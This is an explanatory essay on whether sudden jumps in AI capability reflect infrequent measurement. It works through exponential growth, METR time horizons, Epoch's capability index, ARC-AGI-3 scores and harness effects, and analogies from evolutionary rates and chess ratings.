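# Are sudden jumps in AI capability an effect of how often progress is measured?

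## The claim and what would count as a jump

AI companies show their progress publicly when they release new models. For some weeks or months after a release, that model is the public's best evidence of what AI can do. The next model often scores well above it on tests, and commentators describe the difference as a leap.

A competing explanation is that no jump took place. On this account, capability grows at a nearly constant percentage rate, like money at compound interest, but the public sees it only when a model comes out. When releases are far apart, capability grows a great deal between them, and by more each time than the time before. An observer who expects about as much change as last time then mistakes this steady growth for a jump. The time between two measurements is the *sampling interval*, and *undersampling* means measuring so rarely that nobody can tell from the data how capability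 changed in between.

The explanation makes two claims, and either could be false while the other is true. The first is that AI capability grows steadily and exponentially. The second is that observers check it rarely and underestimate compounding. In its strongest form, the explanation only requires the growth rate to hold across a few successive intervals, so that a forecaster who knew the earlier measurements could have predicted the new one.

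An example makes this plausible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a skilled person. Its January 2026 figures put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, at 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November, at 320 minutes (METR, 2026). Someone who tried only those two models would have seen the task length grow from one hour to more than five in nine months. In between, OpenAI released o3 in April (121 minutes) and GPT-5 in August (214 minutes). With these included, the same increase splits into factors of 2.0, 1.8 and 1.5 and looks gradual.

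Talk of step changes comes mostly from developers announcing models, who have products to sell and investors to convince. When OpenAI released GPT-5, Nathan Lambert wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that the model was on the existing trend line and "nothing like a step change". His post, *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, says that "Lots of small steps make for big change." He also thought that progress had come to feel slower because releases were so frequent and each increment so small. This is the reverse of the sampling explanation, in which infrequent measurement makes steady progress look sudden. Lambert expected abilities to advance somewhat more slowly than products, and thought that GPT-5 strained the case for an exponential takeoff. He uses "step change" loosely, though. In the same post he credits an earlier Google model with a big "step change" on a leaderboard, meaning only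 that it had pulled far ahead of the previous leader.

### Exponential growth on two kinds of axis

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its *doubling time* is the time it takes to double. If the quantity starts at Q₀ and has doubling time d, then after a time t it stands at

Q(t) = Q₀ × 2^(t/d).

A measure that doubles every four months grows from 10 minutes to 80 after one year and 640 after two. It multiplies by eight each year, but the increase is 70 minutes in the first year and 560 in the second.

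On a linear axis, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, the first of those years looks almost flat beside the second, and the curve appears to turn upward at a particular date. That date has no significance, because extending the graph by a year and rescaling it to fit the page moves the apparent bend a year later. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the stretch from 10 to 20 is as long as the stretch from 320 to 640. Exponential growth then becomes a straight line, since log₂ Q(t) = log₂ Q₀ + t/d, and the line's slope is the number of doublings per unit of time.

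A trend of this sort can break in two ways. In a *step*, the line shifts upward once and then continues parallel to its old course. In a *slope change*, it continues at a new angle, with or without a shift. Suppose again that the doubling time is four months. A step worth one doubling puts the series permanently four months ahead of the old trend. If the doubling time instead falls to two months, the change isn't visible on the first day, but after a year the quantity has grown 64-fold rather than eightfold.

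AI progress can jump and speed up at the same time. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, fitted eight curves to each of four measures of AI progress and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. On three measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate working before they answer, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, built from machine-learning problems on which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code, followed a single straight line. Epoch AI adds that several other accelerating curves also predicted well on any one measure, so the exact form of the speed-up remains open.

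METR's estimate of the doubling time also depends on the starting date. It is 196 days using the record since 2019, 131 days using models since 2023 and 89 days using models since 2024. These estimates are compatible with the sampling explanation, but anyone defending it must specify which trend the new model was supposed to follow.

### Three meanings of "jump"

In the simplest sense, a jump is a large change between two consecutive measurements. The move from 60 to 320 minutes counts as one if nobody took a measurement in between. The size of the change depends as much on when measurements are taken as on the technology.

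In a stricter sense, a jump is a departure from the past trend. AI Impacts, a research group that looks to the history of technology for guidance on AI, used this sense in its *Discontinuous progress investigation*. The group first defined a rate of past progress for each historical dataset, then compared the progress at every data point with what they expected from that rate. The size of a *discontinuity* in this sense is the number of years early that the new level arrived. An eightfold improvement within one year is exactly on schedule for a technology that doubles every four months. For one that doubles every two years, it is six years' progress in one, so the new level arrives five years early.

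People also speak of a jump when a system crosses a threshold that matters to them, such as winning a contest or becoming good enough to use at work. An eight-hour time horizon attracts attention because eight hours is a working day. The trend line has the same slope at eight hours as at seven or nine, and METR warns that a model at that level still could not do a professional's whole day of work. But crossing a threshold can have abrupt consequences even when the improvement is smooth. An employer who finds a tool unusable in spring and usable in autumn has good reason to change plans in autumn.

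Undersampling can produce a large change between measurements, but it cannot by itself produce a departure from the trend. If capability grows exponentially at a steady rate, the level expected on a given date is the same however often it was measured before, so two measurements would fall on the trend just as twenty would, apart from measurement error. In the example above, the interval was about 273 days. Over that period, a doubling time of 131 days predicts growth by a factor of 4.2, and a doubling time of 89 days predicts a factor of 8.4. The measured factor was 5.3, which is between the two predictions and gives no sign of a discontinuity. This is a weak test, however, because METR fitted both trends to data that include these same models.

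Sparse measurement can hide a departure from the trend, because a sudden step halfway through and a steeper slope throughout look identical when only the end points are known. Projecting the wrong trend can also create apparent jumps. Someone who extends a straight line on a linear axis to forecast exponential growth will see a jump at nearly every measurement because the forecast is wrong. Even specialists need some judgement to choose the trend. When a historical series was broadly flat and then grew steeper, AI Impacts had to decide whether to treat it as one exponential or two periods of linear growth, and the size of any discontinuity depended on that choice.

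### The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and records how long they need. For others, including most of the longest, it estimates the time. METR runs the model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success at each task length, measured in human time. The horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%, or 80% for a stricter version. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them.

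A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it does not describe how long a model can act alone, and models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. When METR's estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

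METR's time-horizon measure is too coarse to resolve small differences between models. In a note on its limitations, METR (2026) gives error bars of roughly a factor of two in each direction and sees little sense in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Horizons also vary by type of work, and those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The technology writer Ramez Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research work than the benchmark figures imply. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its update that November includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows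 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, and models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. The exponential trend therefore applies to work with checkable answers.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) condenses results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into one number per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method. A model scores near the bottom on a benchmark that is much too hard for it and near the top on one that is much too easy, and an S-shaped curve connects the two:

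expected score = σ(a × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch estimates all these values together, which lets it compare models that took different tests, as long as enough other models took overlapping sets of tests.

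Epoch AI set the scale's arbitrary units by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. Epoch treats it as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This even spacing depends on the assumed shape of the S-curve, and a different shape would stretch parts of the scale.

When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, so a straight line on a graph of the index and an exponential curve on a graph of the time horizon can describe the same progress. The table shows an invented series of models that follows this rule exactly.

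| Month | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 15 minutes |
| 4 | 135 | 30 minutes |
| 8 | 140 | 1 hour |
| 12 | 145 | 2 hours |

Every four months, the index rises by 5 and the horizon doubles. The horizon also forms a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic axis. The shape of one graph therefore can't show whether AI progress is linear or exponential, but a break in the trend should appear on both graphs.

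The rule is only approximate for individual models. Epoch AI's index lists o3 at 146.76 and GPT-5 at 150.00, which implies that GPT-5's horizon is about 1.6 times as long as o3's. METR measured it as 1.8 times as long. Claude Opus 4.5 scored slightly below GPT-5 on the index, at 149.93, but METR gave it a horizon about 1.5 times as long as GPT-5's. That disagreement is within the uncertainty of the two measures.

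### Where AI progress gets sampled

Most graphs of AI progress show a *frontier series*, which consists of the models that each set a new record on some measure, in order of release. In Epoch's scores for 2025, the series includes o3 in April, o3-pro at 148.75 in June and GPT-5 in August. It excludes xAI's Grok 4, which scored 147.42 in July, because that was not a record. Without o3-pro and Grok 4, the series would show one rise of 3.2 points instead of rises of 2.0 and 1.3. Frequent releases can also distort a fitted trend, because a busy period contributes more data points than a quiet one. In one of its checks, Epoch drew straight lines between successive records and used daily values from those lines, so that a faster release schedule would not by itself look like faster progress.

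Business decisions largely determine when AI capability is measured. Developers choose when to release a model, and evaluators test it afterwards. METR takes at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and it skips some notable models. Comparing only GPT-4 with GPT-5 leaves even fewer data points, because it omits every model between them. Competitions held once a year provide only one official result a year.

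Public release dates also leave out models that a company uses internally. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on such models, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old pace. He argues that adding the internal models rules out this reading and shows a steeper slope over the period. He quotes METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

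Some researchers compare models of different sizes instead of tracking progress over time. A laboratory might train versions of a model with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and find that the largest has a skill the middle one lacks. The skill may have developed gradually at sizes in between that nobody trained. The sampling interval in this case is a tenfold difference in size, and shortening it means paying to train more models.

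## The mathematics of measuring an exponential at intervals

Suppose that a capability doubles at a constant pace and that an observer checks it at regular intervals. Let T now stand for the doubling time and d for the sampling interval (the growth formula in the previous section used d for the doubling time). If the capability stands at Q at one look, it stands at Q × 2^(d/T) at the next. Between looks it has grown by the factor

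g = 2^(d/T).

The old level is a fraction 1/g of the new one. The remaining share, 1 − 2^(−d/T), is what the capability has gained since the observer last looked. With a doubling time of four months, the figures are:

| Interval d | Growth factor g | Share of the present level gained since the last look | Actual level ÷ straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.19 | 16% | 1.03 |
| 6 months | 2.83 | 65% | 1.7 |
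| 24 months | 64 | 98% | 32 |

Capability follows the same curve in all three rows. The last column describes an observer who expects each increase to match the one before. After measuring Q/g and then Q, this observer forecasts Q × (2 − 1/g) but finds Q × g, which is g²/(2g − 1) times the forecast. With monthly measurements, the forecast is about 3% too low, and the observer can correct it a month later. With measurements every two years, the capability is 32 times the forecast.

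When the interval d is short compared with T, halving it roughly halves the growth between measurements but cuts the error of a straight-line forecast at each measurement to about a quarter. Even someone who always forecasts in a straight line will therefore rarely be surprised if they measure often enough.

### Why the interval cancels out

On a logarithmic scale the two levels differ by d/T doublings. Dividing by the length of the interval gives the rate of growth:

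[log₂ Q(t + d) − log₂ Q(t)] / d = (d/T) / d = 1/T.

The interval has dropped out, which is why infrequent measurement alone can't put a point above the trend line. With a doubling time of four months, an observer finds a quarter of a doubling per month whether the looks come every week or every two years. If a point does lie above the line, either the measurement is off, the trend has broken, or the observer has drawn the wrong line. (This applies to quantities that can keep growing, such as the time horizon. A percentage score has a ceiling and bends for other reasons.)

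Steady exponential growth looks like a jump only if an observer overlooks either the ratios between measurements or their dates. A linear axis obscures the ratios, because each increase is g times as large as the one before, where g is the growth factor per interval. People overlook the dates when they compare each model with its predecessor without accounting for the time between releases. If a developer releases four versions of a model with gaps of 2, 2 and 12 months, and the time horizon doubles every four months, the horizon grows by a factor of about 1.4 over each of the first two gaps and 8 over the third.

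| Version | Month | Time horizon | Growth since the previous version | Doublings per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 minutes | – | – |
| 2 | 2 | 85 minutes | 1.41 times | 0.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 120 minutes | 1.41 times | 0.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 960 minutes | 8 times | 0.25 |

A user might conclude from the first three versions that each new version raises the number of minutes by about 40%, and so would expect version 4 to reach 170 minutes. It reaches 960. A logarithmic axis doesn't prevent this mistake if the horizontal axis counts versions, because the last segment of the line is then six times as steep as the others. Plotting the same four points against months instead straightens the line.

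The order of the gaps matters too. If they had been 12, 2 and 2 months, the growth factors would have been 8, 1.41 and 1.41, and the same steady progress would have looked like a breakthrough followed by a stall.

### What two measurements leave open

The opposite mistake is to see a smooth trend where there was a real break. The same four-month doubling time predicts three doublings in a year, or eightfold growth, but two measurements a year apart might show five doublings, or 32-fold growth.

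The capability may have gained two doublings in a single day and otherwise kept to its old pace. It may instead have grown smoothly all year with a doubling time of 2.4 months. It could also have followed the old trend for six months and then doubled every 1.7 months. All three paths pass exactly through both points. If each continues at its final pace, the capability will grow 8-fold over the next year after the one-day jump, 32-fold on the smooth path, and 128-fold on the path that changed pace halfway.

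There is also a duller explanation, that one or both measurements were wrong. How large must a step be before an observer can rule that out? Let s be the typical error of one measurement, expressed as a standard deviation in doublings. Progress itself may also be irregular, with good months and bad months around the average. If these ups and downs are independent of one another, their variances add, so that after d months they contribute a variance of σ²d, where σ² is the variance per month. The measurements at the two ends contribute s² each. The measured growth therefore scatters around the expected growth with a variance of 2s² + σ²d. By the usual convention of two standard deviations, an observer can notice a step only if it exceeds about

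2√(2s² + σ²d).

If METR's factor-of-two error bars are read as 95% ranges, s is about 0.5 doublings. Even if progress were perfectly regular, a step would then have to exceed 1.4 doublings, or a factor of 2.7, to stand out between two measurements. There is no settled value for σ², but if it were 0.09, a number invented for illustration, the smallest noticeable step would be 1.5 doublings with measurements a month apart, 2.0 with six months between them and 3.3 with two years. At a doubling time of four months, 3.3 doublings are 13 months of progress, so a sudden step worth a year of progress would go unnoticed between measurements two years apart.

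The formula understates the error by treating the old trend as known exactly, since a trend estimated from a few points adds its own forecast error. It may also overstate the error in another respect, because METR gives different models largely the same tasks, so part of the error is common to both measurements and cancels when they are compared. Taking n measurements on each side of a suspected step reduces the term 2s² to 2s²/n if their errors are independent.

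Two standard deviations is also a low bar when there are many releases to choose from. On a perfectly steady trend, chance produces an apparent upward step of that size in about 2% of intervals. Over 20 intervals, if they were independent, the probability of at least one such step would be more than a third, and commentators are likely to write only about the interval where it appears.

Very short intervals show more precisely when a step happened, but they give poor estimates of the rate of progress, because the measurement error stays the same size while the growth between measurements shrinks. If s is 0.5 and progress is regular, the error in the measured rate is 0.35 doublings per month over a two-month interval, which is more than the true rate of 0.25. Over a year, the error falls to 0.06.

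METR's figures for 2025 show the effect. The doubling from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 took about 50 days. The next two gaps, to GPT-5 and then to Claude Opus 4.5, were each about 110 days and imply doubling times of about 140 and 190 days. Errors of the size METR reports could easily make steady progress appear to slow almost fourfold within a year, as it does here.

### The sampling theorem as an analogy

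The term "undersampling" comes from signal processing. A theorem in that field states that if a signal contains no frequency above B cycles per second, engineers can reconstruct it exactly from samples taken more than 2B times per second. When they sample too slowly, fast oscillations can look like slow ones, which is why wagon wheels in films sometimes seem to turn backwards.

The sampling theorem doesn't give a minimum rate for measuring AI progress, because it applies to signals made up of oscillations below a known frequency, and a curve that rises without end is not such a signal. A sudden step contains arbitrarily high frequencies, so no finite sampling rate would capture it exactly. Widely spaced samples of an exponential still trace the same exponential, unlike samples of the wagon wheel, which can show a false motion. Two exact measurements at any spacing are enough to recover the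 whole curve if the observer already knows that it is an exponential.

The analogy does hold for that proviso. Engineers can fill in the signal between samples because they assume a limit on its frequencies. They sometimes deliberately sample far below the usual minimum and still recover the signal, because they know which band of frequencies it occupies. Drawing a smooth exponential between two AI models also relies on an assumption about what happened between them, which the two measurements can't confirm.

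### Fossils, mice and sediments

In some fields the measured rate depends strongly on the interval. In 1983 the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich compiled rates of evolutionary change in darwins, where one darwin is a change in size by a factor of e (about 2.72) per million years. The rates were around 60,000 darwins in laboratory experiments lasting 1.5 to 10 years, about 400 in animals colonising new places over 70 to 300 years, about 4 in mammals since the last ice age over 1,000 to 10,000 years, and about 0.1 in fossils spanning millions of years.

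The darwin is a logarithmic rate, like doublings per month. If animals had grown or shrunk at a steady exponential pace, all four groups could have had the same rate however long the interval. Harmon, Pennell and colleagues (2021) likewise point out in *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates* that a rate in darwins describes the pace at any one moment only if the trait follows a straight-line trend.

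Evolution seldom moves steadily in one direction. If the animals in a lineage get larger over one century and shrink back over the next, the lineage has changed quickly in each century but has no net change over both. Researchers usually plot the size of the rate and ignore its direction, so such reversals produce high rates over short intervals and low rates over long ones.

Gingerich (2001), in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, distinguished kinds of change by plotting the logarithm of the rate against the logarithm of the interval and measuring the slope. Under a steady trend, the total change is proportional to the interval, so the rate is constant and the slope is 0. In a random walk, where each step is as likely to go up as down, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time, so the rate falls as one over the square root of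 the interval and the slope is −0.5. If a trait fluctuates around a fixed value, a longer interval brings no more change than a short one, so the rate is inversely proportional to the interval and the slope is −1.

He tried the method on a breeding experiment published by the geneticist D. S. Falconer in 1973. Falconer kept 18 lines of mice for 23 generations, breeding six for large size, six for small size and six at random. In the lines bred for large size, the average rate was 0.111 standard deviations per generation whether measured over one generation or three. Individual rates varied widely around this average, but their spread fell from 0.385 over one generation to 0.212 over two. The slopes were −0.24 for the large lines and −0.15 for the small ones, fairly close to the 0 of a steady trend. The slope was −0.84 for the lines bred at random and −1.02 for a large collection of fossil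 data.

The mice bred for size are the closest parallel here to a steady AI trend. Their average rate of change did not depend on the measurement interval, but short intervals gave much noisier estimates of it. The noise also explains why their slopes fell a little below 0, because when the sign of a rate is ignored, random scatter in either direction makes change look faster, especially over short intervals.

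Geologists had found a similar pattern in layers of sediment. In *Sediment accumulation rates and the completeness of stratigraphic sections* (1981), Sadler attributed the fall in measured rates over longer periods mainly to sediment settling unevenly and with gaps. A river may leave several centimetres of mud in a week and then nothing for years. A rate measured over that week covers only the time when mud settled, while a rate measured over a century also includes the years when none did. The ratio of the long-term rate to the short-term rate therefore estimates how complete the layers are, and they look less complete as geologists examine shorter periods.

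However, a rate is an amount divided by a time, so plotting it against that same time can produce a falling line even when the amount doesn't depend on the time. In *Sedimentation Rates, Observation Span, and the Problem of Spurious Correlation*, Schlager, Marsal and colleagues (1998) avoided this problem by sorting their records into three ranges of duration and relating thickness directly to time within each range. For sand and mud, the rate was about 152 millimetres a year over spans of up to a century, 0.31 millimetres over spans from a century to 100,000 years, and 0.11 millimetres over longer ones. The rate fell similarly for carbonate rocks such as limestone. Overall, the rates declined roughly with the square root of time, although the data were few and the ranges very wide. This is good evidence that the gaps in sedimentation are real.

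The evolutionary pattern is more open to dispute. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, argue that measurement error produces most of it, because dividing an error of fixed size by a shorter time gives a larger error in the rate. They randomly shuffled the amounts of change among the time intervals in five published datasets, which destroyed any real connection between the two, and rates still fell as the intervals got longer. In their largest dataset, a model fitted to the real data accounted for 86.9% of the variation in rates, compared with an average of 85.6% for models fitted to shuffled data.

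De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, reach a similar conclusion from six datasets. Variation in the time intervals alone explained more than 99% of the variation in the relationship between rate and time, and they recommend plotting the amount of change, rather than the rate, against time. However, *Three modes of evolution?* (2024) reports a slope of −1 for fossil series and a shift towards −0.5 over still longer periods, which would suggest that evolution behaves differently on different timescales. De Lisle and Svensson tested for such shifts and found no strong support for them.

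A pure exponential measured exactly has neither irregular change nor measurement error. Its logarithm grows at the same rate over every interval, so its slope on Gingerich's plot is 0. Without logarithms, the measured rate rises with the interval. A time horizon that starts at 60 minutes and doubles every four months gains 11 minutes a month over the first month, 18 a month over the first six and 158 a month over the first two years. De Lisle and Svensson note that measured rates rise with the interval only when change accelerates. They expect this to be rare and short-lived in evolution, but an exponential on a linear axis accelerates for as long as it lasts.

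The published record of AI models is less regular than a pure exponential. A frontier series, which tracks the best result so far, stays flat until a new model sets a record, then rises all at once. The measured pace is very high from the day before such a release to the day after, but zero over two weeks with no release. These differences average out over several releases. In this respect, measuring *more* often makes AI progress look more abrupt, whatever happens inside the companies between releases.

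Short windows also complicate claims that AI progress has sped up. METR's fastest estimate, a doubling time of 89 days, comes from its shortest window, which starts in 2024. This could reflect a real acceleration, but it could also be partly chance, because estimates from short windows vary more in both directions. Harmon and colleagues were sceptical of a similar explanation in biology, that life now evolves faster than it used to, because short intervals deep in the fossil record also give high rates. A similar check for AI would estimate doubling times over equally short windows in earlier years. If several of those are also near 89 days, the recent figure is not unusual. If they are consistently longer, the acceleration is more likely to be real.

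## Tests with a floor and a ceiling, and thresholds crossed once

Most AI tests report the percentage of tasks a model completes, and a percentage can't go below 0 or above 100. Steady progress on such a test looks slow at first, then fast, then slow again. Measuring more often won't straighten the curve, because the bends come from the scale.

The S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives a model's expected score p from its capability C and the test's difficulty D, shows how this works. Test designers call the curve's steepness, a, its *discrimination*. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), or the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Their natural logarithm, the *log-odds*, turns the S-curve into a straight line:

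ln[p / (1 − p)] = a × (C − D).

If capability rises by r units a month, the log-odds rise by a × r every month. A score of 10% has log-odds of −ln 9, about −2.20, and a score of 90% has log-odds of +2.20. The distance between them is 2 ln 9, or 4.39, so the time the score needs to climb from 10% to 90% is

4.39 / (a × r) months.

Suppose a × r is 1 per month. The score then takes 4.7 months to rise from 0.1% to 10%, and 4.4 months to rise from 10% to 90%. It rises at a rate of a × r × p × (1 − p), which is 1 percentage point a month when the score is 1% and 25 points a month when it is 50%.

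Frequent measurement can still give some warning. Near the floor, the score grows almost exponentially, multiplying by about 2.7 each month in this example, so an observer who tracked the ratio between successive scores could predict the steep part. But few tests have enough tasks to measure such low scores. On a test of 300 tasks, 0.1% and 0.3% are both less than one task.

Discrimination depends partly on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. When the tasks are all about equally hard, a model fails nearly all of them until it can do nearly all of them, whereas its score climbs slowly when they range from trivial to very hard. Scores on a single test determine only the product a × r, so a rapid climb may mean that AI is improving quickly or that the test covers a narrow range of difficulty.

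### ARC-AGI-3

Scores on one recent test went from floor to ceiling in less than six months. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that builds tests of general intelligence, launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and must work out the controls, the rules and the goal for themselves. The scores below come from 55 games that the foundation keeps private.

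| Date in 2026 | Record holder | Score | Log-odds | Points gained per month | Log-odds gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | −5.29 | – | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | −0.84 | 7.5 | 1.1 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.52 | 24 | 1.0 |

The second score is from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and the third is from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also calls the rise to 62.7% an enormous jump. The pace of improvement more than tripled in percentage points but fell slightly in log-odds. A straight line through the log-odds of the first two scores would have forecast 66% for 3 September, a little more than Astra achieved.

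Three points are very few, however, and the line through them hides a change in the rate of progress. At the start of May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave those two models 0.43% and 0.18%, both below the launch record. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put the record at only 1.5% by about 1 June. With Opus 4.8 included, the log-odds rose by 0.5 a month until June and by 1.9 a month from then until Opus 5.

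Part of that irregularity may be noise near the floor. In a game with five levels, the first level counts for one fifteenth of the score, so completing one first level as efficiently as a person adds about 0.12 points to the total over 55 games. Opus 4.6's launch score equals about four such levels and Opus 4.7's one or two, yet in log-odds the gap between them is as large as a month of progress on the three-point line. Random play also occasionally completes a first level. Such noise is unlikely to explain the whole change of pace. Even if Opus 4.8's score without noise were 3% instead of 1.5%, the log-odds would still have risen nearly twice as fast after June as before.

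The score also depends on how many actions the model takes. For each completed level, the foundation divides the number of actions in its human baseline by the number the model took, and squares the result. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline keeps only 25% of the credit. A model that already completes every level could therefore raise its score from about 30% to 63% just by cutting its actions from 1.8 to 1.26 times the baseline.

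ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. Before the launch, its staff had expected that an AI able to finish a game would still need far more exploration than a person. Because models that understand a game generally come close to people's efficiency, the score comes closer to measuring how many levels the model has understood, although it still partly reflects efficiency.

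The test conditions have also changed. ARC Prize rewrote its default prompt when it tested Opus 4.8, to explicitly invite models to carry notes from one turn to the next. It tested Opus 5 only at the "high" setting for reasoning effort, whereas Astra's 62.7% comes from the "max" setting. Astra scored 54.8% at "high", and using that score lowers the last monthly gain from 1.0 to about 0.8.

A much bigger difference comes from the *harness*, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. At "high" effort, Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter and 54.8% with the Standard harness. That difference is 6.7 in log-odds for the same model, more than the 5.8 gained over the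 whole Standard record from Opus 4.6 to Astra.

The log-odds scale exaggerates tiny differences near the ceiling, as it does near the floor. At "max" effort the Provider Adapter score was 98.6%, which makes the gain from changing harness only 3.7. Even so, anyone who compared scores from before and after such a change would see a jump that did not come from new capability. OpenAI had raised the issue in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard set-up to keep comparisons between companies fair. It now publishes both kinds of score.

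Progress on ARC-AGI-3 appears to triple in pace in late summer because the scores follow an S-curve and are measured in percentage points. The faster climb between June and July is still there in log-odds, but these scores aren't enough to tell whether it was a step at Opus 5, a change in slope or a quirk of the test.

### When every step has to work

Some tasks count as done only when every part succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network. It records how many steps a model completes on average and how often it completes all of them. Over several generations of models, the average rose while the number of complete attacks stayed at zero. Then a model completed the whole attack in some of its attempts.

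Multiplying probabilities can produce this pattern. If a model succeeds at each step with probability q, and the steps are independent, it completes n steps in a row with probability qⁿ. It would complete a 32-step task about 3% of the time at 90% reliability per step, and about 52% of the time at 98%.

The average number of completed steps behaves differently. If a run ends at the first failure, that average is q(1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q). The table shows an imaginary series of models, each failing half as often per step as the one before.

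| Failure rate per step | Average steps completed | Runs that complete all 32 steps | Chance of at least one complete run in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 8.7 | 3.4% | 29% |
| 5% | 15.3 | 19% | 88% |
| 2.5% | 21.7 | 44% | 99.7% |
| 1.25% | 26.2 | 67% | Over 99.9% |

The average rises by four to seven steps each time. The last column, which determines whether newspapers can report a model's first completed attack, rises from less than 1% to 88% in two generations. In a related argument, Rylan Schaeffer and co-authors traced apparent leaps between small and large models to the choice of metric.

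Real attacks don't satisfy the assumptions exactly. A model can often retry a failed step, and some steps are much harder than others. One very hard step in the middle could keep the average number of steps completed flat for several generations of models, and the average could then jump when a model gets past that step. The average is still more useful for forecasting than the number of complete runs, because it rises long before the first complete run. But complete runs are a better measure of the danger, since an attacker who gets through 31 of the 32 steps may gain nothing.

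### Horses and grandmasters

In his essay *Horses*, Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, similarly reasons that machines can improve steadily but catch up with a fixed rival suddenly. Engines improved by about 20% a decade for 200 years, he writes, but horses were unaffected for the first 120 years, and then about 90% of them disappeared within a generation. Computer chess improved by about 50 rating points a year for 40 years, and a grandmaster who won nine in ten games against the programs was losing nine in ten a decade later.

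The chess example can be checked, because the Elo rating system has an exact formula. It converts the difference between two players' ratings into the stronger player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400)).

This is the same S-curve as before in different units. An expected score of 90% requires a lead of 400 × log₁₀ 9, or about 382 points. At 50 points a year, the programs would take just over 15 years to turn a grandmaster's lead of that size into an equal deficit, a change of 763 points. After ten years, the grandmaster would still score about 34%.

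Jones's figures therefore can't all be exact. A swing from 90% to 10% in ten years needs about 76 points a year, rather than 50. The simplest explanation is that 50 is an average over four decades and the programs improved faster while they were overtaking grandmasters. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* also uses a Swedish rating list based on thousands of games between programs on standard hardware, and a gain on that list may not equal the same gain against people. Draws don't explain the discrepancy, because a player who wins 90% of games outright has an expected score of at least 90%.

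The correction makes the word "sudden" harder to justify, because fifteen years is more than a third of the 40-year record. But the formula still supports Jones's claim that a long period of steady improvement has little visible effect. A program 800 points behind a grandmaster has an expected score of 1%, and gaining 200 points raises that to only 3%. For a program equal to the grandmaster, the same gain raises the expected score from 50% to 76%.

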